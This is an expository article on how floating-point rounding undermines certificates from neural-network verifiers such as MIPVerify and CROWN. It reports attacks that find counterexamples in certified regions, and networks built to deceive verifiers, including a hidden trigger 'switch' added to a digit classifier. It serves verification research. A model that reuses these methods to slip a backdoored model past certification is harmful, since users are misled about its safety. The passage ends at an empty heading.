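# Floating-point rounding and the soundness of verifiers for neural networks and tree ensembles

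## What verifiers certify and how floating-point arithmetic rounds

Formal verification of machine-learning models means trying to prove that a trained model behaves as required on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only a sample of inputs. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs, and a certificate is its statement that a property holds throughout a region. Most verifiers treat the model as a function on the real numbers. The computer that runs the model can represent only finitely many numbers and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the program's output can differ from that of the function in the proof. If this changes the model's answer anywhere in a certified region, the certificate is false for the program people use.

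Researchers have been producing such false certificates for neural networks since 2020. A tree ensemble adds or averages the outputs of a set of decision trees. The trees compare inputs with thresholds instead of multiplying them by weights, so tree ensembles do far less arithmetic than neural networks. How much this helps their verifiers avoid false certificates depends on where the arithmetic happens and how it rounds.

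### Robustness, margin, soundness and completeness

The best-known property in this field is local robustness. Take a classifier that computes one score per class and answers with the highest-scoring class. It is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input within distance ε of x gets the same class as x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

Papers differ in how they measure distance. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses the largest change to any single pixel value, while *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Euclidean distance. Under the largest-change measure, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel shift by up to a tenth of the full range at once.

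The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. Ignoring exact ties, a classifier is robust on a region if its margin over every competing class is positive throughout the region. A verifier therefore computes the smallest margin in the region, or a lower bound on it, and checks that the result is above zero. An input in the region with a negative margin is a counterexample.

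A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a counterexample, and complete if it can prove every true property. Neither is much use without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, but it never proves anything. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none counts as complete, since it certifies every robust region. It also certifies regions where it missed a counterexample.

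Complete verifiers for neural networks often translate the problem for a general-purpose solver. Common choices are mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation over linear constraints in which some variables must be integers, and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which extends logical satisfiability with arithmetic. Verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, so these methods can become very slow. Incomplete verifiers mostly rely on bound propagation, which uses lower and upper bounds on the values in one layer to compute bounds for the next. Each step introduces some slack, and the verifiers return "unknown" when the final bounds are too loose. Some verifiers combine the two approaches. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the field's annual competition in 2026, runs fast bound propagation and splits the region into smaller pieces where the bounds are inconclusive,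 according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The real-arithmetic model and the deployed model

Whether a verifier is sound depends on which model its certificates are about. The real-arithmetic model is the function that the network or ensemble would compute without rounding. The deployed model is the function that the running program computes, with its number format, order of operations and hardware. Szász and colleagues say a verifier has theoretical soundness if its certificates hold for the real-arithmetic model, and practical soundness if they hold for the deployed model.

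Neither kind of soundness implies the other. Suppose the smallest margin in a region is 0.000000001 in real arithmetic. A certificate for the real-arithmetic model is then correct, but rounding in the deployed program may bring the computed margin to zero or below. Rounding can also raise a margin slightly below zero to zero. A counterexample among the real numbers may also lie between two numbers that the machine can represent, so the deployed program never receives it as an input.

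Verifiers rarely work from the deployed program. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, describes the usual process, in which a developer trains a model in the PyTorch library, exports it to the exchange format ONNX, and gives the exported file to the verifier. Each conversion can change what the model computes. An ONNX file lists layers and weights, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, observe that it omits too many implementation details for anyone to verify the executed program from it. One such detail is the order in which the program adds its numbers.

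When tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes cases in which the same counterexample produced different outputs on different hardware because of rounding. The organisers therefore scored that year's results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10^-6.

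Tolerances also caused trouble because they loosened the constraints, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another earned credit for a counterexample to the loosened version. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the submitted input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they computed its output with one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU. If that output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^-4, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that certified the region. This matters because a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. The organisers call the rule a compromise. Their reference run is a rounded computation, many verifiers assume real arithmetic, and in borderline cases every verdict depends on the implementation.

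### Where a network layer and a tree ensemble do arithmetic

A typical network layer takes a list of n numbers z_1, …, z_n. Each neuron in the layer multiplies these by its own weights, adds the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

a = w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_n·z_n + b.

After computing a weighted sum of its inputs and adding a bias, a neuron applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The results become inputs to the next layer. ReLU never rounds, because its output is either its input or zero. In Murray's analysis of such networks, rounding enters through the weighted sum and the addition of the bias. A neuron that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image performs 784 multiplications and 784 additions, nearly all of which may round, and the following layers multiply the accumulated error by their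 own weights.

A decision tree starts from its root with a test of the form X < τ, where X is one feature of the input and τ is a threshold fixed in training. The outcome decides which branch to follow, and the tests continue until the path ends in a leaf, which holds a constant, the leaf value. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which one leaf collects everyone with an age below 50 and a height of at least 200. An additive ensemble of M trees, such as a random forest or a gradient-boosted model, returns the sum of the M leaf values that the input reaches:

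T(x) = v_1 + v_2 + … + v_M.

Some ensembles then divide by M to get an average.

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with one range per feature. If the boxes for one leaf from each tree overlap, the overlap is also a box, and the ensemble's output is constant on it. A verifier for trees can therefore search finitely many combinations of leaves, whereas a verifier for networks has to bound a continuously varying function. To check robustness, the tree verifier keeps the leaves that inputs within ε of x can reach and looks for the combination with the worst total.

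Comparing a feature with a threshold introduces no rounding error, as long as both values reach the comparison unaltered. In a tree ensemble, that leaves only the final sum, where rounding can occur. An ensemble of 100 trees performs 99 additions per score and no multiplications, and every term is a constant known in advance.

### Number formats and rounding to nearest

A floating-point number is a whole number, the significand, times a power of two. The format limits how many bits the significand may have. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 bits for the 32-bit format (float32, or single precision) and 53 bits for the 64-bit format (float64, or double precision). Manino and colleagues note that float32 is the usual default in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow.

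Because the number of bits is fixed, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. In float32, the gap is about 0.00000012 just above 1, 1 between 2^23 and 2^24, and 2 between 2^24 and 2^25, so float32 cannot represent odd whole numbers in that last range.

The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded to the format. By default this means the nearest representable number. If the exact result lies halfway between two of them, the rule is "ties to even": the operation returns the one with the even significand. The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one such rounding can cause, so that

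round(a + b) = (a + b)·(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

and likewise for the other basic operations, provided the result is neither too large for the format nor extremely close to zero. In float32 u is 2^-24, about 6 × 10^-8. In float64 it is 2^-53, about 1.1 × 10^-16.

Because of rounding, floating-point addition is not associative. The result can depend on the summation order, meaning the sequence and grouping in which a program adds its numbers. For example, suppose a program computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32 from left to right. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between the float32 numbers 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so the addition rounds to 2^24, which has the even significand. Subtracting 2^24 then leaves 0. If the program subtracts first, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Float64 can represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so both orders give 1, and the same effect appears only at 2^53.

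Programmers seldom choose the order in which the terms of a sum are added. To run faster, numerical libraries split a long sum into blocks and add the blocks in parallel. Boldo and colleagues explain that the block size can depend on the processor's cache, the width of its vector unit, or the number of free cores, which can change between runs on the same machine. Jia and Rinard compared several implementations of one network's first layer, all available through PyTorch, on a standard test set of handwritten digits. The implementations usually differed in their rounding errors, although the weights and images were identical.

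### Monotone rounding and the error of a sum

Rounding does obey some strict rules, and two of them carry most of the weight in arguments about verifiers. The first is that rounding is monotone:

if a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b).

Rounding can make two different numbers equal, but it never reverses their order. If a program adds its terms in a fixed sequence, raising one term never lowers the computed total, because each exact addition and the rounding after it preserve order.

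The guarantee does not extend to every formula that increases in real arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In float32 it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. At the larger input, the exact denominator, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up to about 16.00000381. The denominator has then grown by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the quotient falls. Each rounding is monotone, but an upward error in the denominator lowers the quotient.

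The other rule limits how far a computed sum can stray. For n floating-point numbers v_1, …, v_n,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)·u·(|v_1| + … + |v_n|).

*Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic* (Jeannerod and Rump, 2013) proved that this bound holds for every summation order and every n under rounding to nearest, as long as no result is too large for the format. Older versions had a slightly larger factor, (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u), and required (n − 1)u to be below 1. For a weighted sum of n products, the multiplications round too, so the factor is n·u, and the bound also requires that no product is too close to zero.

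The right-hand side grows with the sum of the absolute values, which can be very large even when the sum itself is small. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the absolute values add up to about 2^25, and the bound allows an error of about 4. The actual error was 1, as large as the correct answer. For an ensemble of 100 trees with leaf values no larger than 0.1 in absolute value, the bound is only about 0.00006 in float32 and about 10^-13 in float64. As Jeannerod and Rump stress, actual errors are usually far smaller than the bound, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

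If each computed score lies within E of its real-arithmetic value, rounding cannot change the sign of a margin above 2E. The model's rounding can therefore cause a false certificate only where the smallest margin in the region is at most 2E, either because the margin is tiny or because large intermediate values have made E large.

### Rounding in the model and in the verifier

A verifier, like the model it checks, is a numerical program that rounds. Murray distinguishes two places where a proof must account for rounding, the model's execution and the verifier's own computation. A proof must handle both, because a remedy for one may not fix the other.

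The standard remedy for rounding in the verifier's own computation is interval arithmetic. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity and rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact result. A verifier can also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions, but this is considerably slower. Both methods can make a certificate trustworthy for the real-arithmetic model, but the deployed model still rounds its own results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed in one summation order can miss outputs that the model produces when it sums in another order.

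Many verifiers do not guard against rounding errors even in their own computation. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that SMT solvers could in principle represent floating-point operations exactly, but that those used for neural networks did not, in order to run faster. MILP solvers typically use floating-point rather than exact real arithmetic, so a certificate that depends on one can be false for the real-arithmetic model too.

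## Adversarial images for inputs that MIPVerify and CROWN certified

Jia and Rinard introduced the first systematic method for turning rounding errors into false certificates in 2020 and presented its final version at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a network and a region into an MILP problem for the commercial solver Gurobi. They chose it because it was open source and the fastest complete verifier they knew of for networks with real-valued weights. Gurobi computes in float64, whereas the networks they attacked ran in float32.

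Jia and Rinard consider two kinds of attacker. The first controls only the inputs to an ordinary trained network and looks for an image whose certificate is false. The second also designs the network, as a supplier might if it needed a certificate for a product. Controlling the inputs was enough to defeat MIPVerify, but the attack on CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, worked only with a specially designed network.

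### Why some certified inputs have tiny margins

Jia and Rinard's Proposition 1 guarantees that some certified regions have margins small enough for rounding to matter, because the scores of a neural network change continuously with its input. To see why, fix a class t and a radius ε, and define

g(x) = the smallest margin of t over its strongest competitor, among all inputs within ε of x.

If g(x) is positive, the network is robust at x and its answer there is t. Let a be an input with g(a) > 0, and let b be an input where the network gives a different answer or is not robust, so g(b) ≤ 0. Moving x slightly moves the region around it slightly, so g is continuous too. It therefore takes every value between g(a) and g(b) on the straight line from a to b. For any E > 0, some input on the line has a smallest margin between 0 and E. The network is robust there in real arithmetic, so a verifier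 that is sound and complete for the real-arithmetic model must certify that input.

If E is the size of the deployed program's rounding errors, this input is a natural place to attack. The proposition does not guarantee a counterexample, though. An attacker must search for an input that the program can represent and at which the rounding error exceeds the margin in the direction that changes the classification.

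The argument fails for tree ensembles because their margins take only finitely many values, and the smallest positive margin may be far larger than any rounding error.

### From a certified image to a counterexample

The attack starts with a test image that MIPVerify certifies and multiplies every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1, which roughly dims the picture. At α = 0 every image is black, and the network assigns the black image to a single class. If the starting image belongs to any other class, the predicted class must change as α decreases to 0, and robustness fails before that change. A binary search of about 24 steps, each with one call to MIPVerify, looks for an α at which MIPVerify certifies the dimmed image but finds a counterexample when α is smaller by 10^-7. Near the point where certification stops, the solver often becomes extremely slow, so the program switches to a coarser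 grid search if a call exceeds 360 seconds.

The result is a natural-looking image x_0 at the edge of certifiability. The attacker then uses MIPVerify to find where in the region around x_0 the margin comes closest to zero. MIPVerify can check whether the margin stays above any chosen number τ, and if it doesn't, MIPVerify returns an input where the margin is lower than τ. A second binary search produces two numbers, τ_0 and τ_1, less than 10^-7 apart. MIPVerify certifies that the margin exceeds τ_0 throughout the region and returns an image x_1 in the region with a margin below τ_1. According to the verifier's own calculation, the margin at x_1 is therefore within 10^-7 of the minimum. An ideal solver could find the minimum by minimising the margin once, but Jia and Rinard found the binary search more reliable because of numerical errors in the solver.

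In the last step, the program adds random amounts of at most 2 × 10^-7 to a four-by-four patch of pixels in x_1 and clips the result to stay within ε of x_0. If the margin computed by the deployed network falls, the program keeps the change and moves to the next patch. It passes over the image up to 1,000 times. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, an adjustment of 2 × 10^-7 is about three float32 steps. Such adjustments barely change the margin in real arithmetic, but they change which way individual operations round. The program works on small patches because errors tend to cancel when many pixels change at once. If the computed margin drops below zero, the image is a counterexample.

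Jia and Rinard designed this search after measuring how irregular the errors are. They took a certified digit, changed one pixel by at most 10^-6, and plotted the largest resulting change in the scores. The change was highly nonlinear, and some of these perturbations caused large fluctuations.

A counterexample counts only if it lies in the certified region. Jia and Rinard checked the distance in float32 and again after converting both images to float64, the format that Gurobi uses. They measured distance by the largest change to any pixel, which takes one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so no error accumulates. Euclidean distance is harder to check because it involves a long sum, where rounding errors can accumulate. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, therefore counted attacks on Euclidean certificates in two ways. On random linear classifiers, about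 50% succeeded by the computed distance, but only about 5% did when a guaranteed upper bound on the distance also had to lie within the certified radius.

### Results for five implementations

Jia and Rinard trained two small convolutional networks using methods that make networks robust and easy to verify. They trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image, followed by layers of 100 and 10 neurons. The MNIST network was provably robust on 94.63% of test images with ε = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 network was provably robust on 44.73% with ε = 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-level pixel scale.

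Each attack needs many slow calls to the verifier, so Jia and Rinard used only 32 randomly chosen certified images from each of the two data sets. They attacked each image under five PyTorch implementations of the convolutions, which gave 320 cases, and found counterexamples in 82.

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
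| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| All five | 16 | 66 |

The attack succeeded most often against the Winograd implementation, in 32 of 64 cases, compared with 50 of 256 for the other four implementations together. Winograd's algorithm speeds up convolution by transforming blocks of the image and the filter, multiplying the transformed blocks, and transforming the result back. This requires fewer multiplications, but the extra additions and scaling factors introduce more rounding error. In the single-pixel test, the Winograd implementation's scores fluctuated about a hundred times as much as those of the others.

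Most of the attack's failures occurred because the verifier was too slow or because its arithmetic differed from the network's. With a limit of 360 seconds per solver call, the attack obtained a near-counterexample x_1 for only 18 of the 32 MNIST images and 26 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed network computed a margin below 8.3 × 10^-7 at x_1. In 18 of these cases the margin was already negative, so the x_1 that MIPVerify returned was itself a counterexample in a region it had certified. The largest computed margin at x_1 from which the attack succeeded was 0.00032.

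In an early version of the paper, Jia and Rinard also let the attacker make one small change to the network. They lowered the constant added to the predicted class's score by τ_0, the margin that MIPVerify had certified. The altered network was still certifiable at x_0, but its smallest margin was almost zero. The number of successful attacks rose from 82 to 115, and the MNIST networks that the attack broke still classified at least 97.83% of test images correctly. Some false certificates had evidently gone undetected before because solver calls near the boundary were slow. Jia released the scripts, trained weights, attack logs and counterexample images in the public code repository *realadv*.

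### Why each implementation has its own counterexamples

Jia and Rinard ran the last step of the attack, a random search, separately for each implementation, because each makes different rounding errors. If the real-arithmetic margin at some image is 10^-7, one program may compute a small negative number and another a small positive one. A certificate can therefore be false for the GPU version of a network and true for the CPU version.

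Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, note that the standard interface for numerical libraries does not specify the order of the steps. They searched for images that the same network classifies differently when it runs on different libraries. On CIFAR-10, they found such images for 9% to 18% of the starting images when both libraries ran on a CPU, and for 95% or 96% when one was Nvidia's GPU library. They attribute the difference to the GPU's separate code for convolutions. They did not test any verifier, but if two implementations disagree about an image inside a certified region, the certificate must be false for at least one of them.

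Some frameworks time several GPU routines just before running a network and pick the fastest, so the order of addition can change from run to run even on a single machine, according to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). Parallel threads on a GPU can also finish in a different order each time. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) examined this with a simple linear classifier and 1,000 identical runs on a fixed input, and concluded that the order can shift the boundary between two classes but cannot change the answer for inputs far enough from that boundary.

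### How close to the edge the false certificates lie

The 82 successes show how often a search that deliberately went to the edge of certifiability found a counterexample there, so they do not imply that a quarter of all MIPVerify's certificates are false. Each false certificate concerns a dimmed image x_0, chosen because a slightly darker version is not robust even in real arithmetic. Where the first search met its target, reducing the brightness factor by another 10^-7 was enough for MIPVerify itself to report a counterexample. Such an error hardly matters to someone who only wants to know roughly how robust the network is.

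The attack also did not refute any certificate for an original test image. Jin and colleagues point out that Jia and Rinard's counterexamples lie outside the certified regions of the original images. Jin and colleagues later found counterexamples for unaltered test images using a different search.

The counterexamples also need very precise pixel values. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, roughly 20,000 times the largest change in the final search. Saving a counterexample in this format would erase its small adjustments, so an attacker would have to pass floating-point values directly to the network. Restricting inputs to the 256 levels does not protect networks in general, however, because all the images on which Möller and colleagues' libraries disagreed used only those levels.

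The attack does refute the claim that a certificate is a proof. A complete verifier is supposed to give the right answer for every region, including those where the margin is almost zero. A user who relies on this cannot tell from the certificate alone whether a particular region is doubtful.

### A purpose-built network that misled CROWN

CROWN did better on the same MNIST images. MIPVerify certified all 32 originals and all of their dimmed versions, whereas CROWN certified 29 of the originals and none of the dimmed versions. CROWN's bounds are loose enough that it returns "unknown" when the true margin is almost zero, so it did not certify the images where rounding mattered.

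An attacker who controls the network can remove this slack. It comes from ReLUs whose inputs may be either positive or negative within the region, because the verifier has to approximate the bend at zero. If a ReLU's input is always positive, the ReLU has no effect and the layer is simply linear. Verifiers commonly merge such a layer with the next one to save time. For three layers, leaving out the biases, the verifier multiplies the weight matrices first and the deployed program works through the layers one at a time:

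verifier: (W_3·W_2·W_1)·x
deployed program: W_3·(W_2·(W_1·x)).

The two expressions are equal in real arithmetic. In floating point, the verifier rounds while it computes the merged weights, and the program rounds after every operation in every layer, so the results usually differ slightly. Bounds that are exact for the merged formula may not contain the values the program computes.

Jia and Rinard built a network around this difference. It takes a random 13-by-13 image and passes it through a convolutional layer and two layers of 16 neurons, with random weights and with biases large enough to keep every ReLU in these layers active throughout the region. These layers feed a single neuron u, also followed by a ReLU. The network gives one class the score u and the other the constant score 10^-7. They chose the bias of u so that the largest value entering its ReLU anywhere in the region is exactly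 zero in real arithmetic. The output of u is therefore zero throughout the region, and the constant class wins by 10^-7.

CROWN proved that the earlier ReLUs were always active and that u was always zero, and certified the region. In the deployed program, a rounding error that lifts the input of the last ReLU above 10^-7 changes the answer. The worst input raises every pixel with a positive merged weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative one by ε. Starting from that input, the same random search found counterexamples for all five implementations. Jia and Rinard allowed up to 10,000 passes because such a small image offers fewer combinations to try.

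The network has no practical use, and the experiment doesn't estimate how often CROWN would issue a false certificate for a trained network. But it does show that incompleteness by itself doesn't protect a verifier from rounding errors. MIPVerify's complete method, which also drops ReLUs that are always active, is vulnerable to them too, as Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*.

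### Asking for a little more than necessary

If false certificates occur near the limit of what a verifier can certify, a user could avoid them by requiring some slack. A user who needs robustness for ε = 0.09999 could ask the verifier to certify ε = 0.1, or could accept a certificate only if the smallest margin exceeds a threshold. This is sensible for ordinary trained networks. The hardest case in which Jia and Rinard's search succeeded began with a computed margin of 0.00032, so requiring a margin of 0.001 would probably have prevented all 82 successes.

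Jia and Rinard reply that such an allowance offers no guarantee, because nobody has shown how large it needs to be. Complete verifiers that compute in floating point come with no bound on their errors, and solvers such as Gurobi accept solutions that violate the constraints within a tolerance. Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify had returned "not a number", the floating-point code for an undefined result, when other researchers applied it to networks with some of the weights removed. An allowance of 0.00001 in ε has no obvious relation to such errors.

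Anyone who controls the network can also easily defeat a fixed margin threshold. In the network built to mislead CROWN, the final layer can multiply both scores by 10^7 and limit them to the range from −2 to 2. This raises the certified margin from a suspicious 10^-7 to 1, but the rounding error grows by the same factor. The attacker can hide the large multiplier by spreading it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

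Subtracting a constant from the radius has the same weakness. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with a bias of 3.3 × 10^9 and up to 1,000 inputs of the same size, and found that the computed radius could be wrong by about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 would not help. The example is extreme because the radius is above 10^16. The relative error is therefore minute, and an allowance proportional to the radius would cover it. But proportional allowances fail when large numbers cancel, because the result may be small while the error still depends on the large numbers. Murray exploited this by adding huge biases that cancel in the next layer, which increased the rounding errors about a millionfold but left the certificates almost unchanged. In Zombori and colleagues' network, rounding switches the output between two very different values, so the error is large.

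A sound allowance therefore requires calculating a bound E on the rounding error of the particular network's scores, and the margin must exceed 2E. Jia and Rinard call finding a tight bound extremely challenging. Switching to Winograd's algorithm or to a less precise number format can also invalidate the bound, so they ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Running the MILP solver in exact arithmetic would help only if the network also computed exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

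Jia and Rinard also propose changing the network so that rounding errors can be undone. If all activations are multiples of a number s_0 and all weights are multiples of s_1, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s_0·s_1. If s_0·s_1 is greater than 2E, where E may be a very loose bound on the error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest such multiple recovers the exact value. All implementations then agree with the real-arithmetic model. Binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, are an extreme case, and Jia and Rinard note that sound and complete verifiers exist for them. The method restricts the kind of network that can be used, and at the time researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for networks with real-valued weights.

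## A network built to mislead a mixed-integer solver

Jia and Rinard's false certificates depended on margins close to zero. Zombori and colleagues designed a network for which MIPVerify gives wrong results for half of the input range, even though the two classes' scores are far apart there. The error occurs in the verifier's own arithmetic, so the explanation starts with the problem MIPVerify gives its solver and what the solver accepts as a solution.

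### From a ReLU network to a mixed-integer problem

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes how MIPVerify expresses a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Each pixel becomes a variable that must stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. The weighted sum in each neuron is already linear, so it becomes an equation, and only the ReLUs need integer variables.

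MIPVerify first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the value z that enters each ReLU, using interval arithmetic and then, where tighter bounds could help, linear programming. If u ≤ 0, the ReLU's output y is always 0. If l ≥ 0, y always equals z. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided, and MIPVerify adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0
y ≥ z
y ≤ u·a
y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

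If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z.

Tjeng and colleagues' basic formulation adds to these constraints the requirement that some other class outscores the correct one, so any solution is a counterexample. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, meaning that no values satisfy all the constraints, MIPVerify certifies the region. This is simpler than minimising the margin, which would be the natural objective.

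The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Where necessary, it then splits the problem in two by fixing one of these variables at 0 in one branch and 1 in the other. The worst-case running time is therefore exponential in the number of undecided ReLUs, but that number is often small. In one MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that only about 121 were undecided for a typical image when each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.1. MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test set and certified the rest, which made this the first MNIST classifier with an exact robustness figure at that ε.

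*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which presents a newer verifier based on the same encoding, still describes MIPVerify as sound and complete. That description is accurate for the encoding if the solver solves it exactly.

### What a solver accepts as a solution

To allow for rounding errors, Gurobi by default lets a solution violate a constraint by up to 10^-6 and an integer variable lie up to 10^-5 from a whole number, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. Both tolerances are absolute, so they stay the same whether a constraint involves thousandths or billions. Users can tighten the constraint tolerance, but only to 10^-9, according to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol*. IBM's solver CPLEX has the same default for integer variables. It also accepts a tolerance of zero, although IBM's *integrality tolerance* notes that rounding may still leave small deviations.

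An example from Gurobi's documentation shows what can pass:

x + 10^8·y = −1, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

These constraints have no solution, because the left-hand side cannot be negative. But x = 0 and y = −10^-8 satisfy the equation, and this y violates its bound by only a hundredth of the tolerance. Gurobi may therefore accept these values or report that the problem is infeasible, depending on the steps its algorithm takes.

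The integer tolerance can cause larger errors in the ReLU constraints. Suppose l = −1000 and u = 1000 for some ReLU, and its input z is −500. The correct output is 0. The solver may set a to 0.00001, which counts as 0, and the constraint y ≤ u·a then permits an output of 0.01. Gurobi calls such leaks "trickle flows" and notes that tightening the tolerance often does little to prevent them. The leak is proportional to u, so MIPVerify's tight bounds reduce it as well as saving time.

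Loose constraints mostly cause errors that a user can catch. The solver may return an input that is not a counterexample, and running the network on it exposes the mistake. A false certificate requires the solver to report that a problem is infeasible when a solution exists. Tightening the tolerances can make this error more likely. According to AIMMS's *GUROBI General Feasibility*, part of the manual for a modelling system that can call Gurobi, the solver may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too low.

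Numbers of very different sizes can have the same effect. Gurobi demonstrates this with a linear program of 2,172 variables and a script that changes its units at random. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the optimum. When the script changed the units by factors of up to 10^7, the solver still found the same optimum, but it took many more steps and warned that its solution violated some constraints. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost immediately and reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi says this is not a bug and recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

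### The arithmetic of the smallest example

Zombori and colleagues' smallest network ignores that advice by a wide margin. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and its three main neurons compute

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(σ·A + 1)
C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1).

Here σ is a moderate negative number, such as −3, and ω is huge, such as 10^17. The first class gets the score C and the second gets 1 − 2C, so the second class wins whenever C is below 1/3.

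At x = 0.75, A is 0.25 and B is also 0.25. The input to C is then about −7.5 × 10^16, so C is 0 and the second class wins by 1 to 0. At x = 0.25, A is 0 and B is 1, and the input to C is

10^17 − 10^17 + 1 = 1.

The first class now wins by 1 to −1. The same happens for every x up to 0.5. Just above 0.5, C drops from 1 to 0 over a distance shorter than the gap between neighbouring float64 numbers, so in practice C is always either 1 or 0.

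The result at x = 0.25 depends on adding the 1 last. Near 10^17, neighbouring float64 numbers are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 1 rounds back to 10^17. A program that adds in this order gets

10^17 + 1 − 10^17 = 0,

and C appears to be 0 there too. The second class then seems to win over the whole range from 0 to 1. Any ω above 2^53 can cause this loss in float64.

Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed program adds the bias last, which the supplier of a network could arrange. The program then computes the correct value, 1, so a certificate for the whole range is false for both the deployed model and the real-arithmetic model. Jia and Rinard's attack on MIPVerify relied on rounding in both the network and the solver, whereas here the error is only in the verifier. Zombori and colleagues do not trace the step at which the 1 disappears. Commercial solvers rearrange a problem with many proprietary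 heuristics, so a user cannot see or control the order in which the solver adds terms.

### What MIPVerify reported

To test the attack, Zombori and colleagues drew 500 values of σ between −15 and −2 and combined each with 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. For each of the resulting 8,500 networks, they used MIPVerify to check whether the input 0.75 had a counterexample between 0 and 1. They ran it with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK. Every network had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported every problem as infeasible.

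Spreading the large weights over 20 or 50 layers makes them harder to spot than a single weight of 10^17. For ω = 2^54, the weights in each layer need to be only about 6.5 with 20 layers, or 2.1 with 50. All three solvers still failed on at least 92% of the networks with ω = 2^54 and on every network with a larger ω. Gurobi's documentation warns against a similar trick, replacing one large coefficient with a chain of small ones. This makes a problem look better without improving its numerical behaviour, because small violations still multiply along the chain.

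Zombori and colleagues then attached the small network to an ordinary digit classifier as a switch, so that a faint pattern absent from normal images changes the classifier's answer. Tjeng and colleagues had reported counterexamples for this classifier on 4.38% of test images. With the switch in place, the classifier's accuracy on the normal test images remained 98.11%, but every test image had a counterexample within ε = 0.1. MIPVerify, using Gurobi, again reported counterexamples on only 4.38%.

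Ordinary adversarial attacks, which search for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, did better. One found counterexamples for more than 30% of the images and another for more than 90%. Both missed the switch once Zombori and colleagues made its trigger pattern more complicated, so testing would not reliably have caught it either.

### Perturbing the weights

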